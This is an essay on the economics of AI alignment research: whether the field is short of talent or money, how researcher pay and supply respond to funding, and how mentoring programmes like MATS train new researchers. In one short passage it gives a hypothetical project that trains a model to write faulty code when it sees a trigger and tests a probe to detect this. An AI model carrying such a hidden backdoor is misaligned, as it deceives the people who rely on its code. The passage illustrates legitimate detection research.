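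Others mean that a good hire is worth far more than her salary, whether or not any post is empty. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker who has it would create much more progress than adding money equal to her salary. This is the most useful meaning for a donor because it compares people with money directly.

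The strongest claim is that no amount of money would produce the needed people in time. 80,000 Hours made this claim about AI safety in 2015, arguing that the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested, so "even raising salaries won't help significantly". It also suggested that donors could rely only on researchers who cared about the problem, because it is hard to tell from day to day whether such research is going well. A claim like this needs to specify a date, because no funder can get fifty more researchers with ten years' experience of alignment by next spring, but one who starts now might have them in ten years.

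### What one more researcher is worth

Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce input its shadow price. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a field has ten senior researchers and $6 million a year, and that every project costs $400,000 including salaries. A project led by a senior researcher produces four units of progress, and one run by junior staff alone produces one. The money pays for 15 projects, ten led by senior researchers and five run by junior staff alone, which together produce 45 units.

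Another $400,000 would fund one more project without a senior researcher and add one unit of output. An eleventh senior researcher would take over a project that junior staff now run alone and raise its output from one unit to four. Her shadow price is therefore three units. Donors would have to give $1.2 million to get those units without her, while her salary might be $200,000.

If the field had only $3.2 million, it could afford eight projects, and two of its ten senior researchers would have no project to lead. Adding an eleventh researcher would then add nothing, while another $400,000 would add four units. The field would now be short of money rather than talent because its budget had shrunk, even though its researchers were as able as before.

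A researcher's value in dollars also depends on what else the money could buy. In the example with the $6 million budget, if a project without a senior researcher produced only half a unit, an eleventh senior researcher would add 3.5 units. That is slightly more than before, but her value in donations would rise from $1.2 million to $2.8 million, mostly because money would be less useful.

80,000 Hours tried to measure such values by asking leaders of organisations connected with effective altruism how much money they would need today to accept a typical recent hire not working, for them or anyone else, for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a median answer of $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. A slightly different question the year before gave medians of $1 million and $250,000.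 In the 2018 survey, a tenth of the answers for a senior hire were $380,000 or less, and a tenth were $20 million or more. On a scale from 0 to 4, leaders rated their organisations 2.8 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint.

These figures are weak evidence, and 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on them. Most of the organisations did not work on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) adds that most respondents seem to have thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes. It also offers other explanations for the high figures. An organisation that can easily raise money gains little from another donation, so it will ask for a very large one in exchange for a colleague, as in the $2.8 million example. Keeping a current employee also avoids a hiring round, which makes them worth more than a stranger of equal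 ability.

Large differences between candidates may also explain some of the high values. In an 80,000 Hours example, three possible hires produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. Net of that time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36 per cent more than the next but adds five times as much value. An organisation can therefore turn away people who look well qualified while placing a very high value on its existing staff.

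In another question from 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, the median leader expected to do 28 per cent more good over three years with twice the funding, and 40 per cent more with twice the quality-adjusted pool of applicants. These answers imply elasticities of about 0.36 for money and 0.49 for applicants. By this measure, leaders still valued extra applicants more than extra money, but by a much smaller margin than a $3 million hire suggests.

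The same article reports 20 people's guesses about how much good a well-informed donor would do by giving away all the winnings from a lottery. The median guess was that $1 billion would do 4.5 times as much good as $100 million, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.65 under a power law. The guesses were about all of effective altruism rather than alignment research, but they show that people who regarded their organisations as short of talent still expected a great deal from extra money.

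### The argument, premise by premise

The case that an extra dollar for alignment research now buys less than it used to has three premises:

1. Progress needs able people.
2. In the short run, their number responds only weakly to money.
3. Money is growing faster than their number.

A simple formula illustrates why an extra dollar buys less progress when money grows faster than the number of able people. Suppose progress is P = k × √(M × N), where M is the money spent, N is the number of able people and k is a constant. The marginal return on money is then proportional to √(N/M), the square root of the number of able people per dollar. If money quadruples while the number of people doubles, an extra dollar buys about 71 per cent of what it did before. If both quadruple, it buys as much as before. The same conclusion holds for any formula in which doubling both exactly doubles progress and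 each adds less as its own quantity grows. If doubling both more than doubled progress, as might happen in a very small field, an extra dollar could buy more even while money outgrew people.

The premise that progress needs able people would be false if a field could make nearly ten times the progress with the same staff by renting ten times as many computers or AI research agents. It would also be much weaker if funders could easily check results, because they could then pay any competent engineer for a probe that passed an agreed test, whether or not she understood or cared about the wider problem. Some alignment work is already close to this, but someone still has to decide which tests matter, and that is hard to specify in a contract.

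The claim that people respond weakly to money would be wrong if a lasting rise in budgets brought in proportionally more researchers of the same standard within a year or two. The evidence is mixed. By McAleese's estimates, the field nearly tripled in three years, which is fast for any profession. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had seen some once hard-to-fill posts attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart. In February 2026, a participant in the online discussion *80,000 Hours says we need more people* complained that there didn't seem to be enough jobs for half of the good people who wanted to work on AI.

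We can't tell from this how many of the newcomers can set a research direction or supervise others. A field can have more junior applicants than it can take on because it has too few people to manage them. The claim that talent is the shortage is more plausible for senior researchers than for junior ones, so anyone who makes it should say which group they mean.

The premise that money is growing faster than the number of able people is the best supported of the premises for now, because philanthropic spending has grown far faster than headcount since 2023. A collapse in AI companies' share prices could reverse this, as could a few years of flat budgets while training programmes caught up. The comparison also leaves out AI companies' budgets, which are unpublished.

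### Can funders buy their way out of the shortage?

The argument depends on the extra money going into research. But a funder who thinks that senior researchers are scarce can pay to train more of them. Suppose training one costs $600,000, including the cost of trainees who never reach that level. In the $6 million field, another senior researcher is worth $1.2 million in donations in her first year alone, so the funder should move money from projects without a senior researcher into training. In a real field, each additional senior researcher would add somewhat less than the one before, so the funder should keep moving money only until the last dollar spent on training does as much good as the last dollar spent on research.

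After that, the distinction between a shortage of talent and a shortage of money loses much of its meaning. One more able person arriving free of charge would still be very valuable, but only because able people are expensive to produce, and funders with a larger budget would produce more of them. Finding able people also takes money. If nobody can tell which of a hundred newcomers will become leading researchers, a funder may have to support all of them for several years to find out, so a shortage of leading researchers is partly a shortage of money for long trials.

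80,000 Hours came to accept part of this view. In its 2018 clarification, it wrote that an organisation can be short of both skill and funding, or of neither. An organisation with a simple model that needs many rare and expensive staff could be short of both. Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey reported neither shortage, perhaps because they lacked managers or good ideas instead. 80,000 Hours also recommended dropping the word "talent" and naming the skilled people who are missing, such as machine learning researchers who understand alignment and could define a new line of work.

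The main reply is that training takes years. If it takes five years to train a senior researcher and the field's budget grows many times over in two, returns can be equal only if someone foresaw the growth and paid for training well before it. Otherwise, until new trainees are ready, a senior researcher will be worth far more than she cost to train.

Funders also don't compare returns as carefully as the objection requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluating applicants and helping decide how much each receives. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024), he described having well over 100 charities to assess. He read most applications once, and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone even with the applicants he looked into further.

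That year he gave low priority to talent development programmes, partly because money seemed short and partly because he expected other funders to favour them. He did the same in 2025. If enough funders reason this way, these programmes can be underfunded even when they offer the better return. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) also gives an argument against this choice. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have much more money to give, which makes it more useful to expand the pool of people and projects it could support.

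So the equal-returns argument describes where a well-run field would end up after some years of predictable budgets. Alignment research has never had those.

### How the verdict has changed

When 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that AI safety lacked people, it had evidence that funders had money left over. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy then added about $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. 80,000 Hours knew of other large donors, including billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. It expected donations from people in effective altruism to grow about tenfold within a couple of years and saw nothing that would expand the workforce as quickly.

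*Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* describes his first round as a recommender, in 2021, when he struggled to find worthy applications and could give as much as he wanted to the good ones. He was scathing about applicants who, although billions of dollars were already available, wanted grants to persuade other people to donate later.

By mid-2023, this assessment had reversed. In *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that for years grantmakers had mostly told him they lacked people and projects to fund. Now he was hearing that one grant round had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported his own work, was short of money. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said he was relying mostly on word of mouth. But *Observations on the funding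 landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) supports his account, citing one of the fund's managers, who expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month over the following six months.

One reader of Wentworth's post blamed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose owners had been major donors until it collapsed in late 2022. The reader argued that FTX's generous grants encouraged many people to start projects or enter the field, and that these people remained after the money disappeared. This is the $3.2 million case from the example, in which the budget shrinks and able people are left without projects.

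Even then, money was not clearly scarcer than talent. In a comment on Wentworth's post, someone from the research nonprofit FAR said that it could definitely use more funding but would still rather hire a person who met its hiring bar than have her take a well-paid job and donate, though the two options had become much closer than before. Another commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough, so the funding shortage may have been partly due to limited grantmaking capacity rather than to how much donors were willing to give.

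When Zvi returned as a recommender in 2024, he found "an embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications as in 2021 and consistently better ones. In 2025 there were even more good applications, and many of the organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support. Quality had improved partly because applicants now normally needed a preliminary grant of at least $10,000 before the recommenders considered them. The fund also supports many kinds of charity besides alignment research. With those qualifications, Zvi's experience is good evidence that worthy organisations went short of money in both years.

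It can't tell us whether they still do. Donors are spending far more in 2026, and good applications may not have kept up.

### Willing people without posts in China

Independent AI safety work in China is the clearest current example of a field limited by funding. An autumn 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that the field's main bottleneck there is material rather than ideological. Its author had met many ambitious, talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. There were almost no jobs for them apart from poorly funded doctoral study and a handful of posts, and graduates who worried about AI were expected to get a "real" job eventually.

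Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, worth a combined $2.2 trillion, and one or two of them could finance a sizeable AI safety field. But a 2016 law places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support approved causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

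In China, the government and the institutions it backs lead the work on AI safety, usually alongside other duties. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of people who already work elsewhere, and it started without its own budget or staff.

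ChinaTalk's evidence about the people is anecdotal, and those willing to do alignment research may not be good at it. If a donor suddenly paid for 200 junior posts, there might well be too few senior researchers to direct them. But the first few posts would probably go to able people who now do something else, so an extra dollar should buy more there than in a field where every experienced researcher already has several offers.

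Foreign donors have difficulty getting money into China. Under another 2016 law, foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. One researcher found that in the following years many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting the same share from within China. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would be unlikely to allow large foreign grants even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks. An American donor could probably do a lot of good with $10 million in Chinese AI safety, but would have great trouble spending it there.

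## How far higher pay brings in more researchers

In most countries a donor can at least offer researchers more money. The supply elasticity of researchers, often written as ε (epsilon), determines how many more people this brings in. It is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by one per cent. If ε is 0.5, doubling pay increases the number of researchers by about 41 per cent, and if ε is 1, it doubles the number.

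Suppose all researchers earn the same pay, w, and their number, N, grows with pay to the power ε:

N = a × w^ε

Here a is a constant. If employers spend their whole budget, S, on pay, then S is w × N, so

S = a × w^(1+ε)

Pay is therefore proportional to spending raised to the power 1/(1+ε). Substituting this into the first equation shows that the number of researchers is proportional to spending raised to the power ε/(1+ε). The rest of any increase in spending goes into higher pay.

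| ε | Researchers at ten times the spending | Pay at ten times the spending | Cost of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 3 times current pay |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 2 times current pay |
| 3 | 5.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times current pay |

Hiring one more researcher costs more than her own pay because employers have to raise pay to attract her and, as in the example from 80,000 Hours, give everyone else the same raise. To recruit 1 per cent more people, employers have to raise pay by 1/ε per cent, where ε is the elasticity of the supply of researchers. This increases the budget by about 1 + 1/ε per cent. In that example ε was 1, so hiring the eleventh researcher cost about twice the old salary.

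The exponent ε/(1+ε) is the elasticity of the number of researchers with respect to money, the first of the three elasticities that make up θ. Setting it to 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, means assuming that ε is 1.

### When the assumptions fail

If employers could keep existing staff on their old pay and offer each newcomer just enough to join, ten times the money would pay for 4.4 times as many researchers when ε is 1, compared with 3.2 times if everyone were paid the same. They can do this only to a limited extent, because existing staff find out and can leave. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data to employers, found that AI research scientists hired in the past six months had median base salaries up to 10 per cent above those of colleagues at the same level.

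Research budgets also pay for computers, offices and administration, whose prices don't rise when researchers become scarce. If these make up half the initial cost per researcher and ε is 1, ten times the money pays for four times as many researchers.

Researchers drawn in by higher pay may be less or more able than those already in the field. If the best-suited people join first, as Ekerdt and Wu argue, the number of researchers will grow faster than the amount of competent work. But low pay may have kept out some very able people who had better offers, and a raise would bring them in.

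The formula also holds other employers' pay constant. If AI companies double their pay, a nonprofit may have to double its own just to keep its current staff. Part of the new philanthropic money could go to these raises without adding any researchers.

### What public research spending did to scientists' pay

The best-known study of who gains from extra research money is Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared scientists' and engineers' wages in census survey data with changes in US federal research spending. Goolsbee expected much of any increase in spending to go to higher wages, because most research spending is on salaries and higher pay does little to increase the number of trained scientists. He found that it did, and estimated that conventional studies, which ignored the higher wages, might overstate the effectiveness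 of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent.

Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. It did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, which makes it less likely that Goolsbee was measuring a general rise in engineers' pay.

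He estimates that the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, which raised federal research spending by 11 per cent as a share of the economy, raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. If total spending on physicists also rose by 11 per cent, it paid for only about 4.5 per cent more of them, which implies an ε of roughly 0.7. The true figure could be higher, because defence money may have raised spending on physicists by more than 11 per cent, or lower, because many physicists were paid by private employers, whose budgets did not rise with the government's.

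Goolsbee also found that employers who received no government money had to pay the higher wages too. The same could happen in alignment research. If a large grant lets one nonprofit raise its salaries, a smaller one may have to match them with no new money, and can then afford fewer people.

Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used Goolsbee's results to argue for a different policy. For twenty years, American governments had used tax credits and grants to encourage firms to do more research. Romer objected that nobody had asked where the additional researchers would come from. If the number of scientists is fixed, every firm that hires one takes her from somewhere else, and in the end the subsidy only raises wages. He calculated that spending another 1 per cent of national income on research, then about $100 billion a year,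 would require about 500,000 more research workers at $200,000 each.

Romer doubted that universities would train more scientists and engineers in response to higher pay. An assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none provided its graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included them in their application packets. Undergraduates also dropped out of science, with 12 per cent of white students starting out intending to major in natural science but only 8 per cent graduating in it. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number awarded to Americans rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000.

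Romer wanted the government to pay for supply directly, for example through grants to universities that increased their share of science graduates, and through a new kind of graduate fellowship. He considered the objection that firms could spend a subsidy on equipment instead of people. He answered that if this was the aim, subsidising only equipment would be much cheaper, because it made up just 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending. Equipment takes a far larger share in much of today's AI research, so the objection is stronger for alignment than it was for the laboratories Romer had in mind.

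His main argument also applies less directly to a small field. The United States could not easily get 500,000 more researchers by taking them from other research, since that would only move the shortage. Alignment employs several hundred technical researchers and could in principle double that number without noticeably affecting the overall supply of machine-learning researchers. For alignment, ε therefore depends heavily on how willing people in neighbouring fields are to switch.

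### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how willing American biomedical scientists are to change topics for money. The National Institutes of Health sometimes set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier publications and recorded who applied. If a scientist applies for a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but ignores a small one, that shows roughly how much money would make the change worthwhile.

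*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a general audience, estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million in expected funding to change 30 per cent of what they studied, which is more than any of the institutes' common grants pays. An earlier draft of the study, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a qualitatively small change would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Familiarity with a topic mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a topic in the top 1 per cent for closeness to a scientist's earlier work had about 100 times as much effect on applications as one at the 80th percentile.

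Myers also compared grant winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who missed out because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. A funder who wants a professor to move into alignment permanently may therefore have to keep paying well beyond a first grant.

The $4 million in these figures would still pay for research, and Myers found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. Biomedical scientists also have laboratories, equipment and reputations tied to one subject. Someone who already trains language models can use much of the same code to study how they fail, so switching to alignment should be easier for her than switching to brain tumours would be for a cell biologist. She would still need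 time to learn which questions matter. Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. An alignment funder could offer one, such as six months' salary with no results due at the end.

### Pay in 2026

Switching is harder when the present job pays very well. Pave has pay records from more than 9,000 companies, including 80 per cent of a Forbes list of 50 leading AI companies. At one senior grade, the median new AI research scientist received shares or options worth $4.09 million. Base salaries differed much less between AI jobs, with machine-learning engineers earning the most at that grade, $321,000. If the shares are spread over four years, as is common, a senior research scientist gets roughly $1.3 million a year including salary. Pave sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in making the market look hard to follow, but the gap is too large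 for this to explain.

New laboratories can offer shares worth even more on paper. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 such companies, founded over two years with $23 billion in funding between them. Pave found that, among private companies in the San Francisco Bay Area that had raised at least $1 billion, the top tenth of share grants to the most senior research scientists started at between $45 million and $60 million. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, has raised $2 billion and is in this funding bracket, though Pave doesn't name companies. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell and may turn out to be worthless.

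Pay has also risen outside California. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports monthly pay of up to 90,000 shekels in Israel, before stock options. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* cites a researcher in China who said that an ordinary specialist now expected annual pay of more than 2 million yuan, up from just over 1 million a year earlier. A headhunter in the same article estimated that about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model.

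AI companies can afford these offers. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was $6.6 million per employee, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the person, since one mistake in training a large model can waste tens of millions of yuan. A nonprofit has no such losses to avoid and no shares to offer. If it paid a senior researcher, say, $300,000, that would be less than a quarter of the $1.3 million.

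Evidence on where safety researchers go when they leave AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Some start companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, which has raised $8 billion. Others leave to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that competition between developers made it harder to put safety first. Researchers who move to a new laboratory don't necessarily add to alignment research. Safe Superintelligence plans to make AI systems more capable while keeping safety ahead. Only slightly more than half of the 29 new laboratories have published any code, so other researchers may learn little from their work.

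### Hiring from AI companies, and from each other

When a nonprofit hires someone who was making AI systems more capable, alignment gains a researcher and capability research loses one. People who want more time to solve alignment before systems become very powerful count both as gains. But the loss to capability research is often small. If the company hires a replacement who does 90 per cent as much, it loses only a tenth of the first researcher's work. Companies that can pay can find replacements, although they sometimes hire only about as many people as they lose. 宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

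The second part matters more if she knows something that few others do, such as how to lead the training of a large model, and the company cannot hire another such person for months. But she is also the hardest to hire, because leaving can mean giving up shares she has been promised but does not yet own. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion in June 2026, and employees could already exercise about $50 billion of them. Much of the remaining $48 billion gives employees a reason to stay. But an employee who has made several million dollars can afford to take a nonprofit salary, so the IPO may also make some people cheaper to recruit.

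Hiring from an AI company's own alignment team adds nobody to the field. The move may still help if the researcher can publish more freely or criticise her former employer, but she will probably lose access to its unreleased models.

Nonprofits can also spend a lot of money bidding for one another's staff. For example, two nonprofits might each employ ten researchers at $200,000. If one offers $300,000 to recruit from the other, the other might raise all its salaries to match, and the first would then have to pay its own staff the same. Together they would spend $6 million a year instead of $4 million on the same 20 people. The researchers could save the extra $2 million or give it away, but it would buy almost no extra research. Part of it would be well spent if some of the 20 would otherwise have left for AI companies, and a researcher who changes employer may do better work under a better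 supervisor. A funder can check whether nonprofits are mostly bidding against one another by asking where new recruits would otherwise have worked, and where the people who turned the job down went.

### How many people could switch

The pool outside the field is much larger than the field. Meta's 778 new research scientists in one year outnumber the 600 or so people McAleese counted in technical AI safety research worldwide. Meta's departures give a rough idea of the size of its research staff. Pave found that 21.8 per cent of non-managerial AI staff left their employers over a year. At that rate, Meta's 785 departures would imply about 3,600 research scientists, though its rate may be higher and some of these scientists may not work on AI. Five employers of that size would have 18,000 research scientists, and if 3 per cent of them moved into alignment, the field's technical staff would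 nearly double.

Past growth also suggests that higher spending brings in more people, but less than proportionally. Philanthropic spending in 2025 was about 5.5 times its yearly level in 2023 and 2024, while by McAleese's estimates the number of staff grew 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an ε of about 1.5. This is a very weak estimate, because the years don't match and the headcount includes people whose salaries AI companies pay.

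Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for researchers at firms that sell machine-learning services to other businesses. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 such firms, which employed about 3.3 million people. They used keyword filters and language models to identify likely researchers from LinkedIn profiles, then estimated headcounts with a statistical model. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong technical research skills (80 per cent confidence interval 252 to 3,165), or about one employee in 2,900.

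Finding so few people among so many is difficult even with a good classifier. The final method correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of unsuitable people in a test set. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 240,000 people in a workforce of 3.3 million, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of researchers. When Schons and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic, the median estimate was nine researchers among 2,000 employees, which they acknowledged was implausibly low. They searched only in English, so they may also have missed firms in non-English-speaking countries.

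They also tested what such people could do. In a three-day trial in July and August 2025, eight organisations had to write and test a method for removing knowledge from a language model in stages. Three scored over 90 per cent and earned a recommendation for technical safety work, two earned a conditional one, and three earned none. Schons and colleagues had approached 97 companies, more than half of them outside the 403, and only 20 had applied, so the trial shows that capable teams can be hired but not how common they are. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30 and 40 per cent, but those models are more than a year old, so their scores are little evidence of what AI agents can do now.

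The firms charged between $45 and $350 an hour, apart from two that did the trial for free. Over 2,000 hours a year, that comes to between $90,000 and $700,000 per person. Schons and colleagues kept the individual results confidential, so we don't know whether the cheaper teams did good work. A nonprofit can pay a contractor $350 an hour without giving its own staff a raise, an advantage that the formula leaves out.

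Contractors still need senior researchers to direct them, though. Even highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction and specify the results. Small firms said they had little spare capacity, and large ones wanted contracts above a minimum size. A funder could probably use these firms to do well-specified engineering quickly, but not to start new lines of research.

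### Motivation and pay

Many people in the field think that motivation matters more than pay, and there is evidence that scientists will give up income for work they value. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all the job offers they received. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25 per cent less than firms that did not. Stern compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which hid the discount in comparisons between people. The sample was fairly small, but the study's design makes it more convincing than a survey asking scientists what they care about.

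A discount of that size would not close the pay gap in AI. Taking 25 per cent off $1.3 million leaves nearly $1 million, while the illustrative nonprofit salary of $300,000 would mean a pay cut of about 77 per cent. Some people will accept this, but probably few of those with the best offers will. Researchers who care about alignment can also work on it at Anthropic or Google DeepMind without giving up the money, so caring about it doesn't necessarily lead them to choose a nonprofit.

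The worry about high pay is that it attracts people who don't share the field's aims, because the additional recruits would not have come for less. If free to choose their own projects, they might run another probe study that is sure to produce a paper, when the field needs someone to spend a year on a problem that may lead nowhere.

This is less serious when an employer can easily check the work. In the consultants' trial, it was easy to check whether the method ran and gave sensible results, and the engineers' views on AI risk made no difference. It is much harder to check whether a senior researcher has chosen the right problem, so it makes sense to ask more about motives when filling those posts.

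Low pay is also a poor test of commitment. Someone with savings can accept it without caring much about alignment, and a committed person with student debt may have to turn it down. A nonprofit that raises its senior salaries from $200,000 to $300,000 will attract few people who could earn $1.3 million elsewhere, but it may keep an experienced researcher who has just had a second child and was about to leave.

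## Senior researchers and how fast new ones can be trained

When such a researcher leaves, a nonprofit loses more than her own work. If she supervises three junior researchers, somebody else has to check their plans and results, and her colleagues may already be supervising as many people as they can. The nonprofit might get hundreds of applications for a junior post, but very few from people who could replace her.

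Junior researchers can become senior ones, but they learn slowly and mostly from people who are already senior. A shortage of senior researchers therefore limits how fast new ones can be trained.

### Research taste

A junior researcher who can run any experiment she is given still needs someone to choose which experiments to run. Researchers call the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing "research taste". It includes planning a project of a sensible size and deciding what to do first without constant guidance.

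Suppose a junior researcher wants to train a model to write faulty code when it sees a trigger, then show that a probe can detect this. A supervisor with good research taste might notice that all the faulty examples come from one website, so the probe could score well by recognising the website's style. She might also ask whether any developer would act differently if the probe worked. Without her, the junior researcher might take four months to discover both problems.

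Research taste takes years to learn because researchers get so little feedback on their choices. Someone who starts two projects a year has made only ten choices after five years, and the results can mislead her, since a good question may have a dull answer. A supervisor can give much faster feedback, criticising ten ideas in an afternoon, and much of what supervisors know is hard to write down. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training nonprofit MATS, says that producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and it often requires apprenticeship with scarce mentors.

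### What employers told MATS

MATS places aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, and in late 2025 it asked employers what kind of people they needed. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and summarised his impressions, without saying how many interviewees held each view. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS raises money to train researchers and asked for donations at the end of the report, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of talent.

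Teichman concluded that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise the talented juniors who wanted to join, even where they had the money to hire. A senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed hardly any supervision, which usually meant experienced researchers. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues and gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

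The report uses three types of researcher that MATS described in 2024. Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators work quickly within an existing direction, using each experiment to choose the next. Amplifiers manage people and projects, and understand the research well enough to help the other researchers. In late 2025 employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experimental work.

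AI tools had already raised what employers expected of people. Teams at some AI companies were starting to let agents build entire software features. Senior engineers could see when an agent's code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview with Kidd, describes coding agents as lowering the engineering barrier to AI research. This is compatible with lower demand for juniors, because a beginner may now be able to run experiments that she couldn't have programmed herself, while employers have less reason to pay her for programming. Teichman's evidence is employers' opinion, not a measurement of anyone's work with and without the tools. If employers do stop hiring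 juniors, they will have fewer people to promote later.

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) found a milder shortage of research leaders. They began their 31 interviews partly to check the common claim that the field mainly lacked such leaders, and found it only somewhat accurate. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed good people managers more than original thinkers. Small organisations usually formed around a founder's ideas and had plenty to work on. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

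Both reports describe organisations that could use more juniors if they had people to manage them. But by late 2025, employers also wanted more research taste, even from Iterators. Some of the change may come from interviewing different people. MATS hasn't systematically checked the 2024 report against what happened later, and the report's predictions did not all agree, so employers' expectations of what they will need in two years are weak evidence.

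### More than two thousand fellows a year

Most junior researchers now enter the field through fellowships, in which they typically spend a few months on a project under a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence and conversations with people in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to its author's unpublished research.

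SERI, a Stanford initiative on existential risk, started MATS in late 2021 as a pilot with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors for the first full programme, and its *Winter 2023* lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors for the next. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that an AI system appears to have produced. A companion page, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, puts the number of mentors at about 100 per programme. If these figures are right, MATS has about four times as many fellows as in 2022 and fourteen times as many mentors, so it has grown by adding mentors rather than by giving each one more fellows.

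MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded organisations in the field. The evidence for such figures is weaker than it looks. In a 2024 survey reported by Richards, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46 per cent of alumni (72 of roughly 157) had answered. If everyone who didn't answer had left alignment research, the true share would be about 36 per cent, and if all of them had stayed, about 90 per cent. The 78 per cent also includes the 29 per cent of respondents doing independent research, some of whom may have been between jobs or living on short grants. A 2025 survey was also voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

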